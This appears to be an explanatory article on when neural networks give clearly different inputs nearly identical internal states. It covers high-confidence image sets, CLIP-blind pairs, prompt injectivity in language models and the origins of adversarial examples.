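They sampled this set by starting from an image of uniform random noise and repeating two steps until the confidence passed 0.9. The first step moved the pixels along the gradient of ln p(c | x) to raise the confidence, and the second clipped pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. They used up to a million such samples per class to estimate the dimension of the set in two ways.

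The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples spread out in. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances of the samples along their D principal directions, it is

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

If the samples vary equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others, PR is 100. If nearly all the variation lies in one direction, PR is close to 1.

The two-nearest-neighbours method, or 2NN, estimates the set's dimension, which is how many numbers are needed to specify a position within it. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. In a set of dimension d, this ratio exceeds a value μ with probability μ⁻ᵈ. The second neighbour is therefore more than 10% further away than the first for 83% of samples if d is 2, but for only 15% if d is 20. In high dimensions, 2NN underestimates the dimension unless the number of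 samples is enormous, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their 2NN figures for networks as lower bounds.

| Model and class | Pixel values | PR, network's set | 2NN, network's set | PR, natural images | 2NN, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 classes | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 | 10 | 21 |
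| CLIP, full-size images, scenes such as a bedroom | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 | about 45 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet classes | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – | about 20 | – |

The ImageNet test used a confidence threshold of 0.8. CLIP has no fixed classes, so the set for each caption contained every image with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to it. An ordinary photo typically scores about half that against a vague matching caption, so the set for "a photo of a cat" probably contains very few photos of cats.

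Salvatore and colleagues also gave CLIP a meaningless caption, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The set of images that scored highly for it had a dimension statistically indistinguishable from those of the sets for real scene descriptions. Samples from both kinds of set looked like noise, so CLIP gives some noise images a high score whether or not the caption means anything. But the estimated dimensions could also be similar because they mostly reflect the random noise at the start of each search.

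### What the dimension estimates measure

In the strict mathematical sense, the set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence has the full dimension of the image space, as long as the set contains at least one image. The network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so if an image has a confidence of 0.95, all images close enough to it have more than 0.9. For CIFAR-10, the set therefore contains a small 3,072-dimensional neighbourhood around that image. This is true however robust the network is. It would also be true for people, since a photo of a cat still shows a cat after an invisible change to every pixel.

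Requiring inputs to produce exactly the same output, which makes them metamers, can reduce the dimension of the set, while a confidence threshold does not. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, near a given input, the metamers of a smooth function with d inputs form a set of dimension d − r. Here r is the rank of the Jacobian, which is the number of independent input directions that affect the output.

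The contrast between 3,060 and 10 must therefore concern how widely the sets spread, which the participation ratio (PR) is suited to measure. Adding invisible noise to natural photos gives the set full dimension in the strict sense, but it adds so little variation that the PR stays near 10.

The starting noise is a more serious problem. Uniform noise varies equally in all D = 3,072 directions, and its measured participation ratio with N samples is about D / (1 + D/N), or 3,063 for a million samples. The ordinary network's figure is almost the same, at about 3,060. Salvatore and colleagues' other measurements help explain this, because in ordinary networks the search reached the class after moving only a short distance, and the final images had the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. Most of the measured spread could therefore come from the random starting points.

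The result still matters because it shows that almost any noise image is close to one that the network confidently labels "cat". But it describes distance, not the fraction of all images that the class contains. The network can't assign more than 90% confidence to two classes for the same image, so ten classes can't each fill nearly all of image space. A set can also have full dimension but a tiny volume. For example, if each of the 3,072 pixel values could vary over only half its range, the resulting box would contain about one in 10^925 of all possible images, which is still around 10^6,473 different 8-bit images.

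Salvatore and colleagues are therefore right that a network can accept far more images than a person would, even if those images are a negligible share of all images. One could estimate the share directly by classifying unaltered random images and counting how many exceed the threshold, but such a sample would miss a very small share.

### Dimension, distance and robustness

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to explain why the dimension should matter for adversarial examples. Suppose a class is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, and both its centre and the test image are random points in the cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from the image to the ellipsoid is approximately

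(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

The factor 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the dimensions, so each of those adds 1/6 to the squared distance. Along the other d dimensions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the ellipsoid's centre, and the ellipsoid covers the first R of that distance. For D = 3,072 and d = 20, with radii between 6 and 30, the expected squared distance is about 509, almost as much as the 512 between two random images. In simulations with a full-dimensional ellipsoid, the squared distance fell to about 50, but the formula gives only about 11 because it replaces the unequal radii with a single average.

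This drop depends on the radii as well as the dimension. If every radius were 1, a full-dimensional ellipsoid would still be at a squared distance of about 468. Salvatore and colleagues chose the larger radii so that the ellipsoid's volume would roughly match their estimate for an ordinary network. Even the simulated squared distance of 50 is far more than an adversarial attack needs, since changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3. The model shows how a high dimension can bring a class closer, but it doesn't by itself produce adversarial examples.

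The main test compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets by both measures. For the most robust networks, the sets had a participation ratio of about 250 and a 2NN estimate of about 150. The search also had to move further to reach these networks' classes. The average squared distance was close to zero for the networks with the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for those with the lowest-dimensional sets.

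These results partly answer the objection about starting noise. The search began from the same kind of noise for every network, so the noise alone can't explain why the participation ratio was 3,060 for one network and 250 for another. For a network with 71% robust accuracy, the horse, dog and deer samples were recognisable and had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. For a network with 43% robust accuracy, none of the samples was recognisable, and the ratios ranged from 1,397 for dog to 3,016 for frog.

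But dimension and distance are not independent evidence here. The further a search has to move an image, the less of its original noise remains, and the more the network's gradients determine the result. PR may therefore fall partly because the class is further away. The comparison also shows only a correlation, since nobody trained these networks to have low-dimensional sets and then checked whether they became robust.

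Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement for the "truck" class, starting from natural photos instead of noise. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two were closely correlated across networks. In the less robust networks, images classified as trucks are therefore close to ordinary photos as well as to noise. The researchers did not re-estimate the dimension from photos, which would have tested more directly how much the noise contributes.

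### CLIP-blind pairs

How often photos nearly collide depends on what the network is for. Classifiers are trained to bring photos of the same class together in their last layer. The most important near-collisions are between photos that look clearly different but have nearly the same embedding in a general-purpose model such as CLIP, whose embeddings other systems use for many tasks.

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images, for near-collisions. They called two images a CLIP-blind pair if their cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions.

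The MMVP benchmark uses 150 of these pairs. Each image comes with a simple question about the visual detail that CLIP missed, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so random guessing would score 25% on average. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which would be about 92% of pairs if their mistakes were independent.

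Most of the chatbots tested scored below 25%. The exceptions were OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini, and GPT-4V still scored more than 50 percentage points below people. These tests date from late 2023 and early 2024, so they are weak evidence about current chatbots.

Tong and colleagues also made MMVP-VLM, a version that tests CLIP-type models directly. It has 135 image pairs, 15 for each of nine kinds of visual detail, such as direction, quantity and viewpoint. The model has to match each image in a pair with the right caption. Ten models scored between 19.3% and 39.3%. Larger models and more training data clearly helped with only two kinds of detail, colour and the state of an object. The original CLIP scored 19.3%, partly because the benchmark began with pairs that this model confuses.

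Later work has raised the scores by training the image encoder to preserve more detail. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un²CLIP*, took an image generator that reconstructs pictures from CLIP embeddings, kept it fixed, and adjusted the encoder to improve the reconstructions. This raised the original CLIP's score to 32.6%. On the question version, the chatbot LLaVA-1.5 improved from 24.7% to 31.3% with the adjusted encoder.

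*Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) combines reconstruction with a loss that keeps the embeddings of different images apart. This raised the original CLIP's score to 33.3% and that of SigLIP, a newer model of the same type, from 37.8% to 43.0%, the best score in a comparison of four improvement methods on six models. SigLIP's gain is only seven more pairs out of 135, and the two methods differ by only one pair on the original CLIP. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting the scores for individual kinds of detail, where one pair changes the score by 6.67 points.

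### From benchmark scores to a collision rate

The encoder may have kept the detail even when the answer on this benchmark is wrong. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so two embeddings can still differ in ways that another network could use. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) describes pairs of images that look alike except for a detail needed to answer a question. Their average CLIP similarity was also 0.95, and people could reliably see the difference.

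*VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines one failure on an MMVP image of a gloved hand holding a cup. The chatbot LLaVA-Next-8B answered that the cup was on a surface, although features related to gloves were active in its image encoder. When the question mentioned a mitten, the chatbot answered correctly. The encoder had kept the relevant information, but the language model hadn't used it. *Readout Blindness* (2026) reports a similar problem with spatial direction in vision-language models. Their encoders retain it, but their similarity scores don't reflect it.

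The selection method can also miss collisions, because it excludes any pair of photos with a high similarity in both CLIP and DINOv2. Other pairs may have a low DINOv2 similarity because of differences people consider unimportant, though the researchers' manual inspection should have removed most of these.

CLIP-blind pairs show that ordinary photos can have very similar embeddings despite a visible difference, but the 150 pairs were selected, so they can't be used to estimate how common such pairs are. Even a rate of one in a billion pairs would produce about 500 collisions in a collection of a million photos. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to record how many pairs they checked, as they have for Apple's image-matching system NeuralHash, and have people judge a random sample of the matches.

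## Do language models give different prompts the same internal state?

An image classifier must have collisions because it reduces thousands of pixel values to a few logits. A language model, by contrast, turns a short prompt of a few tokens into a state of thousands of numbers, so there is room for every short prompt to have its own state. In exact arithmetic, almost every language model gives different prompts different states. But real computers round numbers, and different states can still be very close.

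### From a prompt to the next token

A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 128,000 entries in Llama 3.1. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and updates these lists, called hidden states, layer by layer. In each layer, attention adds a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. Most chatbots are decoder-only transformers, in which a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last position's hidden state can depend on the whole prompt.

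The model predicts the next token from this last-token state alone. If h is the state after the final layer, the probabilities are

p = softmax(W · norm(h)),

where norm rescales h to a standard size and W turns it into one score per vocabulary token. Two prompts with the same h give every possible next token exactly the same probability.

### Why exact collisions have probability zero

Nikolaou and colleagues consider a decoder-only transformer with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. They draw its initial weights at random and train it for any finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. They prove that, with probability one, no two different prompts have the same last-token state.

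The theorem holds even though GELU gives some pairs of negative numbers the same output. It only concerns a finite set of prompts, and two of them could collide only if they produced exactly matching values. The proof shows in three steps that this almost never happens.

The proof starts from the fact that the model is built from real-analytic functions, which equal a power series near every point. For two fixed prompts, the squared distance between their states is then an analytic function of the weights, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Suppose a toy model has a single weight θ and gives two prompts the states θ² and 3θ. The prompts collide only if θ is 0 or 3. Finding one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different states is enough to rule out a distance that is zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token, the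 weights can pass that token's embedding straight through. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can copy information about the first difference to the last position.

The second step uses random initialisation. The usual starting distributions, such as the normal distribution, have a density, so they give zero probability to any set with no volume. For example, a random θ has zero probability of being exactly 0 or 3. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that at least one pair collides is also zero.

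The third step, training, needs a separate argument because it moves the weights deliberately. In the toy model, gradient descent on the loss (θ − 3)² with a step size of 0.5 moves every starting value to exactly 3, where the prompts collide. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen to a transformer trained with cross-entropy. Each training step stretches and bends the space of weights but can flatten it only on a set with no volume, so the weights still have a density afterwards.

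The proof requires analytic activation functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero, although a wide enough ReLU layer can still be injective. This exclusion matters little in practice, since all 18 widely used language models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed have analytic activation functions. It is also possible to build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

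The assumptions about training are less realistic. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer and to other smooth training methods such as Adam, but notes that the result doesn't cover clipped gradients or low-precision updates, both of which are common. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from hidden states to next-token probabilities under the same assumptions.

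### Looking for collisions among real prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models from six families: GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-4 and TinyStories. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other text, and compared all of the roughly 5 billion pairs. No pair collided. The smallest distances between last-token states were all well above 10⁻⁶, the threshold marked for a collision:

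| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The last-layer figures are approximate, because a second comparison in the same paper gives 1.274 for Llama and 1.136 for Mistral.

A further test took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. For Gemma 3-1B this meant about 34 billion pairs per prompt, or 343 billion in total, and again there were no collisions. These tests cover only a tiny share of all possible prompts.

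If no two prompts share a state, one could in principle work backwards from the state to the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, recovers the exact prompt using the hidden states at every position of one layer, not just the last token's. Injectivity guarantees that only one prompt matches a given state, but *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that finding that prompt efficiently is a separate problem.

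### Different states can be very close

The theorem sets no minimum distance between states. In fact, near-collisions must exist among long prompts even in exact arithmetic, because a bounded space has room for only so many well-separated points. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, use a standard result of this kind. In a ball of radius r in d dimensions, at most

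(1 + 2r/ε)ᵈ

points can all be more than ε apart. The final normalisation keeps a model's last-layer states inside such a ball. If d is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000^4,096 prompts of 4,096 tokens. They can all be more than ε apart only if 1 + 2r/ε is at least 128,000, so some pair must be within about r/64,000. For prompts twice as long, the closest pair must be within about r/8,000,000,000.

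We can't tell from this argument what the close prompts look like, and they may be gibberish, as most long strings of tokens are. Among the real prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues tested, the closest pairs were nearly identical. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they were mostly pieces of Python code that differed only in a few blank lines at the end. These aren't near-collisions in the sense used here, because the inputs aren't clearly different. But the researchers sampled existing text and did not search for unrelated prompts with similar states. Others have done this kind of search for text embeddings.

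### How close are ordinary prompts?

Von Strauss measured how close language models come to a collision. The separation margin m is the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts in a given set. Rounding or noise that moves every state by less than m/2 can't make two of them equal. A larger disturbance can, by moving the two closest states to their midpoint.

The experiments ran 100,000 film reviews and web texts through Llama 3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. No two prompts had the same state at full precision. The smallest distance between states depends on a single pair, so von Strauss instead measured the distance from each prompt's state to its nearest neighbour and reported the 1st percentile. In a small GPT-2 trained from scratch, this distance stayed at about a fifth of the average length of a state throughout training, which fits the theorem's claim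 that training doesn't create collisions.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, von Strauss also counted the pairs within 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² of each other. At full precision, near-collisions appeared only at the 10⁻² tolerance and only in early layers, and were gone by the middle of the network. This agrees with the smallest first-layer distance of 0.001 in the table above. The margins grow with depth partly because the states get longer from layer to layer. When von Strauss divided the margins by the states' average length, they stayed roughly flat.

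As prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, the scaled margins stayed fairly stable. A second measure, the distance between two states divided by the number of positions at which the prompts differ, fell as prompts got longer. Unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so this ratio would fall about 32-fold over that range even if the distances stayed the same. Von Strauss interprets the fall as a sign that longer prompts come closer to colliding, but the stable margins are better evidence of how length affects collisions.

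### More prompts than states

On a real computer, long prompts must have exact collisions for the same reason as image files: there are more possible inputs than outputs. A 16-bit number has at most 2¹⁶ values, so a state of 4,096 such numbers has at most

2^(16 × 4,096) = 2^65,536

values. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are 128,000ⁿ prompts of n tokens. Since 128,000 is about 2^16.97, prompts outnumber states once 16.97 × n exceeds 65,536, which happens at about 3,860 tokens. Beyond that length, some prompts must share a last-token state bit for bit. At 10,000 tokens, there are more than 10^31,000 prompts per state on average. These numbers match Llama-3.1-8B, and many current models accept much longer prompts.

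Some colliding prompts differ in at least half their positions. To see why, suppose we choose prompts of n tokens one at a time, and after each choice discard every prompt that differs from the chosen one in fewer than half its positions. Each choice discards at most 2ⁿ × 128,000^(n/2) prompts, so we can choose at least (√128,000 / 2)ⁿ, or about 178ⁿ. When n is about 8,800, the chosen prompts outnumber the possible states, so at least two of them have the same state.

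None of this contradicts the theorem, which is about real numbers. There are infinitely many real numbers between 0 and 1, so any number of prompts can have different values in that range. But if we cut eleven such values to one decimal place, at least two must become equal, because only ten results are possible (0.0 to 0.9). The proof also assumes that the weights have a density, which weights stored in 16 bits cannot have because they can take only finitely many values.

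The count applies only to the last-token state. Each new token adds about 17 bits of text to a prompt, but it also adds a position with its own 65,536-bit state. The states at all positions, which SipIt uses, therefore have more than enough bits in total to encode the prompt.

### Rounding states to four bits

The count shows when collisions become unavoidable, but coarse rounding can cause them in much shorter prompts. Von Strauss ran models normally and then rounded the stored states to 8 or 4 bits per number. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8-bit rounding caused no collisions among the sampled prompts, while 4-bit rounding caused 1,713 colliding pairs. The collisions were concentrated in the deeper layers, and near-collisions rose sharply in the last third of the network.

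The margin explains why finer rounding is safe. If the rounding step is δ, each of the d numbers moves by at most δ/2, so the whole state moves by at most √d × δ/2. This is less than half the margin, and so can't cause a collision, whenever

δ < m / √d.

For a state of 4,096 numbers, √d is 64. The margin in Llama's last layer is 0.620, so any step below about 0.0097 is safe. Larger steps may also be safe in practice, because the rule is based on the worst case.

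Von Strauss's rounding was especially coarse because the largest number in each layer set the rounding step for all the others. If that number is 150, the 4-bit step is 300/15 = 20, and every value between −10 and 10 becomes zero. At 8 bits, the step is only about 1.2. Setting the step separately for different parts of the state would probably reduce collisions.

Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in several models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits. The smallest last-layer distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 2.281 with 4-bit weights and 6.597 with 8-bit weights, compared with 1.274 at full precision. Rounding the weights changes the model slightly, but its states can still take many values, whereas rounding the states merges them directly. The larger distances don't necessarily mean better separation, because the rounded models' state vectors may be longer.

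### Long, repetitive prompts

Repeating the last token of a long prompt can leave the last-token state nearly unchanged, for a reason that has little to do with counting. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence of tokens with a copy that repeats the last token once more. They proved that the two last-token states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that information about position fades with distance. They call this representational collapse.

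Different prompts can produce nearly the same internal state because attention takes averages. The average of fifty identical values is the same as the average of fifty-one, so a model has little information to distinguish fifty 1s from fifty-one. If other text comes first, the extra 1 changes the average slightly, but its share shrinks as the prompt gets longer. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) derives a similar bound. If two inputs share a long text and end in the same token, the distance between their final states is at most a constant divided by the length of the shared text.

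Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B, a model from 2024. They asked it how many 1s a sequence contained and compared the states for sequences that differed by a single 1. At about 50 digits, the difference was close to the smallest the computer's number format could represent. The difference shrank more slowly when random digits replaced the repeated 1s. A comma after every third digit kept the states well apart in a copying task.

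Low numerical precision makes different prompts more likely to produce the same internal state. Between 1 and 2, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/128, so two numbers that differ by less than that can round to the same value. Rounding can therefore make prompts of a few dozen tokens indistinguishable in practice, although collisions are guaranteed only at thousands of tokens, when there are more possible prompts than internal states.

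Nikolaou and colleagues, by contrast, found that the smallest distance in GPT-2 and Gemma 3 first rose with prompt length and then levelled off. The two results are compatible because Nikolaou and colleagues compared different passages of text, while Barbero and colleagues compared prompts chosen to be almost the same. Representational collapse is weak evidence for near-collisions between clearly different inputs, since a person would have trouble telling fifty 1s from fifty-one at a glance. But it matters for tasks such as counting, where the extra digit changes the right answer.

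Barbero and colleagues linked the effect to errors in Gemini 1.5, Google's leading model at the time. When they asked it for the last digit of a long string of 1s ending in 0, it began to answer "one" once the string reached about 300 digits. But they couldn't inspect Gemini's internal states, and its answers improved considerably with a hint that the digit might not be a 1. The information may therefore still have been present at an earlier position, even if the model didn't use it.

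Later work suggests that models learn to limit this averaging. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the first token in a typical prompt. This token carries little information, so attending to it leaves the other states mostly unchanged and helps keep neighbouring positions distinct. It also limits how much one word affects the rest. The effect of replacing "greatest" with "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B spread much further when the special first token was removed. Attending to the first token slows representational collapse, but it may therefore also make a model less sensitive to some changes of wording.

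### Tokens that stay hard to tell apart

Two prompts can also have similar states when they differ by a single token and the model barely distinguishes the two alternatives. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this problem to rare tokens, because training updates a token's embedding mainly when that token appears in the text. The paper estimates that during training on 200 billion tokens, the rarest tokens receive about 1,660 updates and the most common about 1.66 billion.

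They then inserted pairs of similar tokens into the same sentences and compared the hidden states in a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters. The pairs included numbers such as 1847 and 1851, the drug names ibuprofen and acetaminophen, and the words "their" and "there". Each pair's states were almost the same through most of the network and separated only in the last few layers. The states for the numbers remained close even in the final layer.

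Near-collisions between internal states are a problem because the feed-forward network stretches distances by at most some factor L, so two states δ apart have outputs at most Lδ apart. If the correct outputs are C apart, at least one of the actual outputs must be wrong by (C − Lδ)/2 or more. For example, with δ = 0.01, L = 3 and C = 1, that error is at least 0.485.

Jaiswal and colleagues argue that once the middle layers erase a difference between tokens, it can't be recovered. Their measurements don't show that the difference was erased, since the states moved apart again near the final layer. The distances in early layers may also look small partly because the state vectors there are short. "Their" and "there" are common words, so rarity can't explain every close pair.

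Their proposed remedy gives more direct evidence about rare tokens. They trained a model in which every layer can look up the current token's identity again. Its prediction error was 9.0% lower than the standard model's on the rarest tenth of tokens and 2.4% lower on the most common tenth, and its states for the similar tokens were further apart. The new model also has extra lookup tables, so some of the gain may come from its greater capacity.

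### Close states and identical answers

Very different states can lead to the same next token, as in the Llama-3.1-8B prompt pairs described earlier. Nikolaou and colleagues added "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to the end of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The models predicted "dog" every time, but the closest last-layer states were 3.5 apart in Mistral-7B and 18.9 apart in Phi-4-mini.

Close states can also lead to different answers. *Prometheus Mind* (2026), a paper on adding memory to an existing language model, reports a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the hidden states for "wife" and "brother". The model still continued "My wife is" and "My brother is" differently. Three directions accounted for 86% of the variation among the states of such relationship words, and cosine similarity mostly reflected this shared structure. The difference between "wife" and "brother" was small,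 but later layers could still use it.

The direction of a difference therefore matters as well as its size. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, gives a formula for small changes. If a state changes by v, the next-token probabilities change by about

½ vᵀFv,

measured in nats, a unit of information. F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the probabilities are to each direction. Suppose the sensitivity is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A change of 0.1 in the first direction shifts the probabilities by 0.5 nats, while an equally large change in the second shifts them by only 0.00005.

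If two prompts produce exactly the same last-token state, the model is only guaranteed to give the same probabilities for the first token of the answer. To produce the second token, the model runs attention over the states at every earlier position. These can still differ between the two prompts, so the answers can begin with the same word and then diverge. Meyer and colleagues note that predicting several tokens depends on the whole prompt, not just the final state.

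## Why can a tiny change flip a model that ignores large ones?

As in the linear example, a network can respond strongly to changes in one direction and ignore changes in thousands of others. That alone doesn't explain why a shift of only a few brightness steps per pixel is enough to flip the label. Some explanations concern how small changes add up inside a network, and others concern where its sensitive directions come from, so several can be true at once.

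### Small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave almost linearly, not because they are extremely nonlinear, as early speculation held. In the linear score described earlier, 3,072 shifts of about 0.0003 add up to 0.96, and researchers deliberately build networks that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. The best evidence for this view is that a single gradient-sign step also fools nonlinear networks, even though it is the exact worst case only for a linear model. One such network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

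A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a gradient-sign step crosses many of these regions, more than a step in a random direction does. A photo and its adversarial version therefore lie in different linear regions, which rules out the strictest form of the linear explanation. But the slopes may change only slightly from one region to the next, so the network could still be nearly linear along the step. Salvatore and colleagues argue that pure linearity also can't explain why attacks with many small steps work better than single-step attacks.

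Linearity leaves a further gap, because useful differences between photos add up too. Suppose dog photos differed from goose photos by 0.2 in every value, always in the direction that raises the score. Their scores would then differ by 0.01 × 0.2 × 3,072, or about 6.1, and a shift of 0.96 would flip neither. Linearity explains how small changes accumulate, but not why ordinary photos have scores so small compared with the resulting shift.

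### How far away is the decision boundary?

Let f(x) be the score of the network's chosen class minus the score of a rival class. The rival wins when f drops below zero, so the decision boundary is where f(x) = 0. For a small change v,

f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·v,

where ∇f(x) is the gradient. To reach the boundary, ∇f(x)·v must equal −f(x). A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so v must have a length of at least |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖. A step straight against the gradient needs exactly this length, which gives the estimate

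distance to the boundary ≈ |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖.

In the linear example, the dog's score is 0.48 and the gradient's length is 0.01 × √3,072, or 0.55. The boundary is therefore about 0.87 away. Changing each of the 3,072 values by 0.016, or four brightness steps, covers that distance.

An input's distance to the decision boundary can be small because its score is small or because the score's gradient is long, and test accuracy doesn't reveal a long gradient. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) proposes that the boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, until it lies close to the data. For example, if each input has two numbers, with dogs at (1, 0) and geese at (−1, 0), the scores x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ classify these inputs identically. But the dogs are 1 away from the first score's boundary and only about 0.1 away from the second's,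 because the second score's gradient is about ten times as long.

Even an untrained network can have a boundary close to an input. If the weights w of a linear score point in a random direction, the cosine between w and an input x of d values is typically about 1/√d in size. The distance from x to the boundary, |w·x| / ‖w‖, is then about ‖x‖/√d. That is 1.8% of the input's length for a CIFAR-10 photo and 0.26% for a photo of 224 by 224 pixels.

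Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved a similar result for deep networks. Their theorem concerns a ReLU network with a fixed number of layers, one output and independent normal weights. The narrowest layer, counting the input, must be wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest. For any fixed non-zero input x, with probability at least 1 − p, some step along the gradient flips the sign of the output, and the length of this step is at most

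c · √(log(1/p) / d) · ‖x‖.

The step also reverses the output's sign and leaves its magnitude at least as large as before. The proof shows that the gradient barely changes over this distance, even though ReLU has a corner at zero.

The constant c grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the guarantee weakens in deeper networks. Bartlett and colleagues show that a random ReLU network whose depth grows fast enough with d can be almost constant. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but nearly all its inputs collide, as expected from the shrinking angles in deep random networks. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, and the researchers leave open whether these stay close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply.

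### Why random noise usually fails

In the linear example, random noise of the same size as the attack typically moved the score only about 1/55 as far, because noise spreads its length over all 3,072 directions. Noise therefore typically has to be about 55 times as long as the attack to move an input as far towards the boundary.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, calculated how rarely noise succeeds. If a flat boundary is at distance r and the noise is a random point in a ball of radius R, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

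½ (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

This is zero when R equals r. They also trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart and found adversarial examples for about 90% of the test images. They tried 2,000 random changes on each of these images.

| Noise radius, relative to the attack found | Most that a flat boundary allows, per try | Images flipped by at least one of 2,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | about 10⁻¹⁹² | 0.17% |
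| 5 times | about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.57% |
| 10 times | about 10⁻⁷ | 40.57% |

On ImageNet, noise ten times the size of the attack flipped a ResNet-50's output on only 2.5% of the vulnerable images, which fits the prediction that noise becomes less effective as the number of pixels grows. But in the CIFAR-10 experiments, noise succeeds far more often than it could if the boundary were flat and at the measured distance. The boundary may be curved, or the attack may not have found the shortest path to it. If the true distance were half the measured one, the limit in the last row would rise to about 1% per try.

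For the same reason, training on noisy images gives little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with every pixel randomly raised or lowered by the attack's full step size, it still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial digits.

### Predictive features that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the sensitive directions often correspond to real patterns in the data. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the paper defines a feature as any number f(x) computed from the input and scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input.

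Suppose a feature f(x) measures a faint texture and is +1 for 90% of dogs and −1 for 90% of geese, with the signs reversed for the rest. If the label y is +1 for dogs and −1 for geese, the average of y·f(x) is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the texture is useful. If an invisible change can shift f by 2 in any photo, an attacker can lower the average to −1.2, and the texture then indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize a network for using such a feature.

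To test whether attacks exploit useful features, the researchers altered each training photo slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled the photo with that class, so the new labels looked random to a person. They trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on unaltered photos with correct labels. It classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 photos correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In the same test on a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9%.

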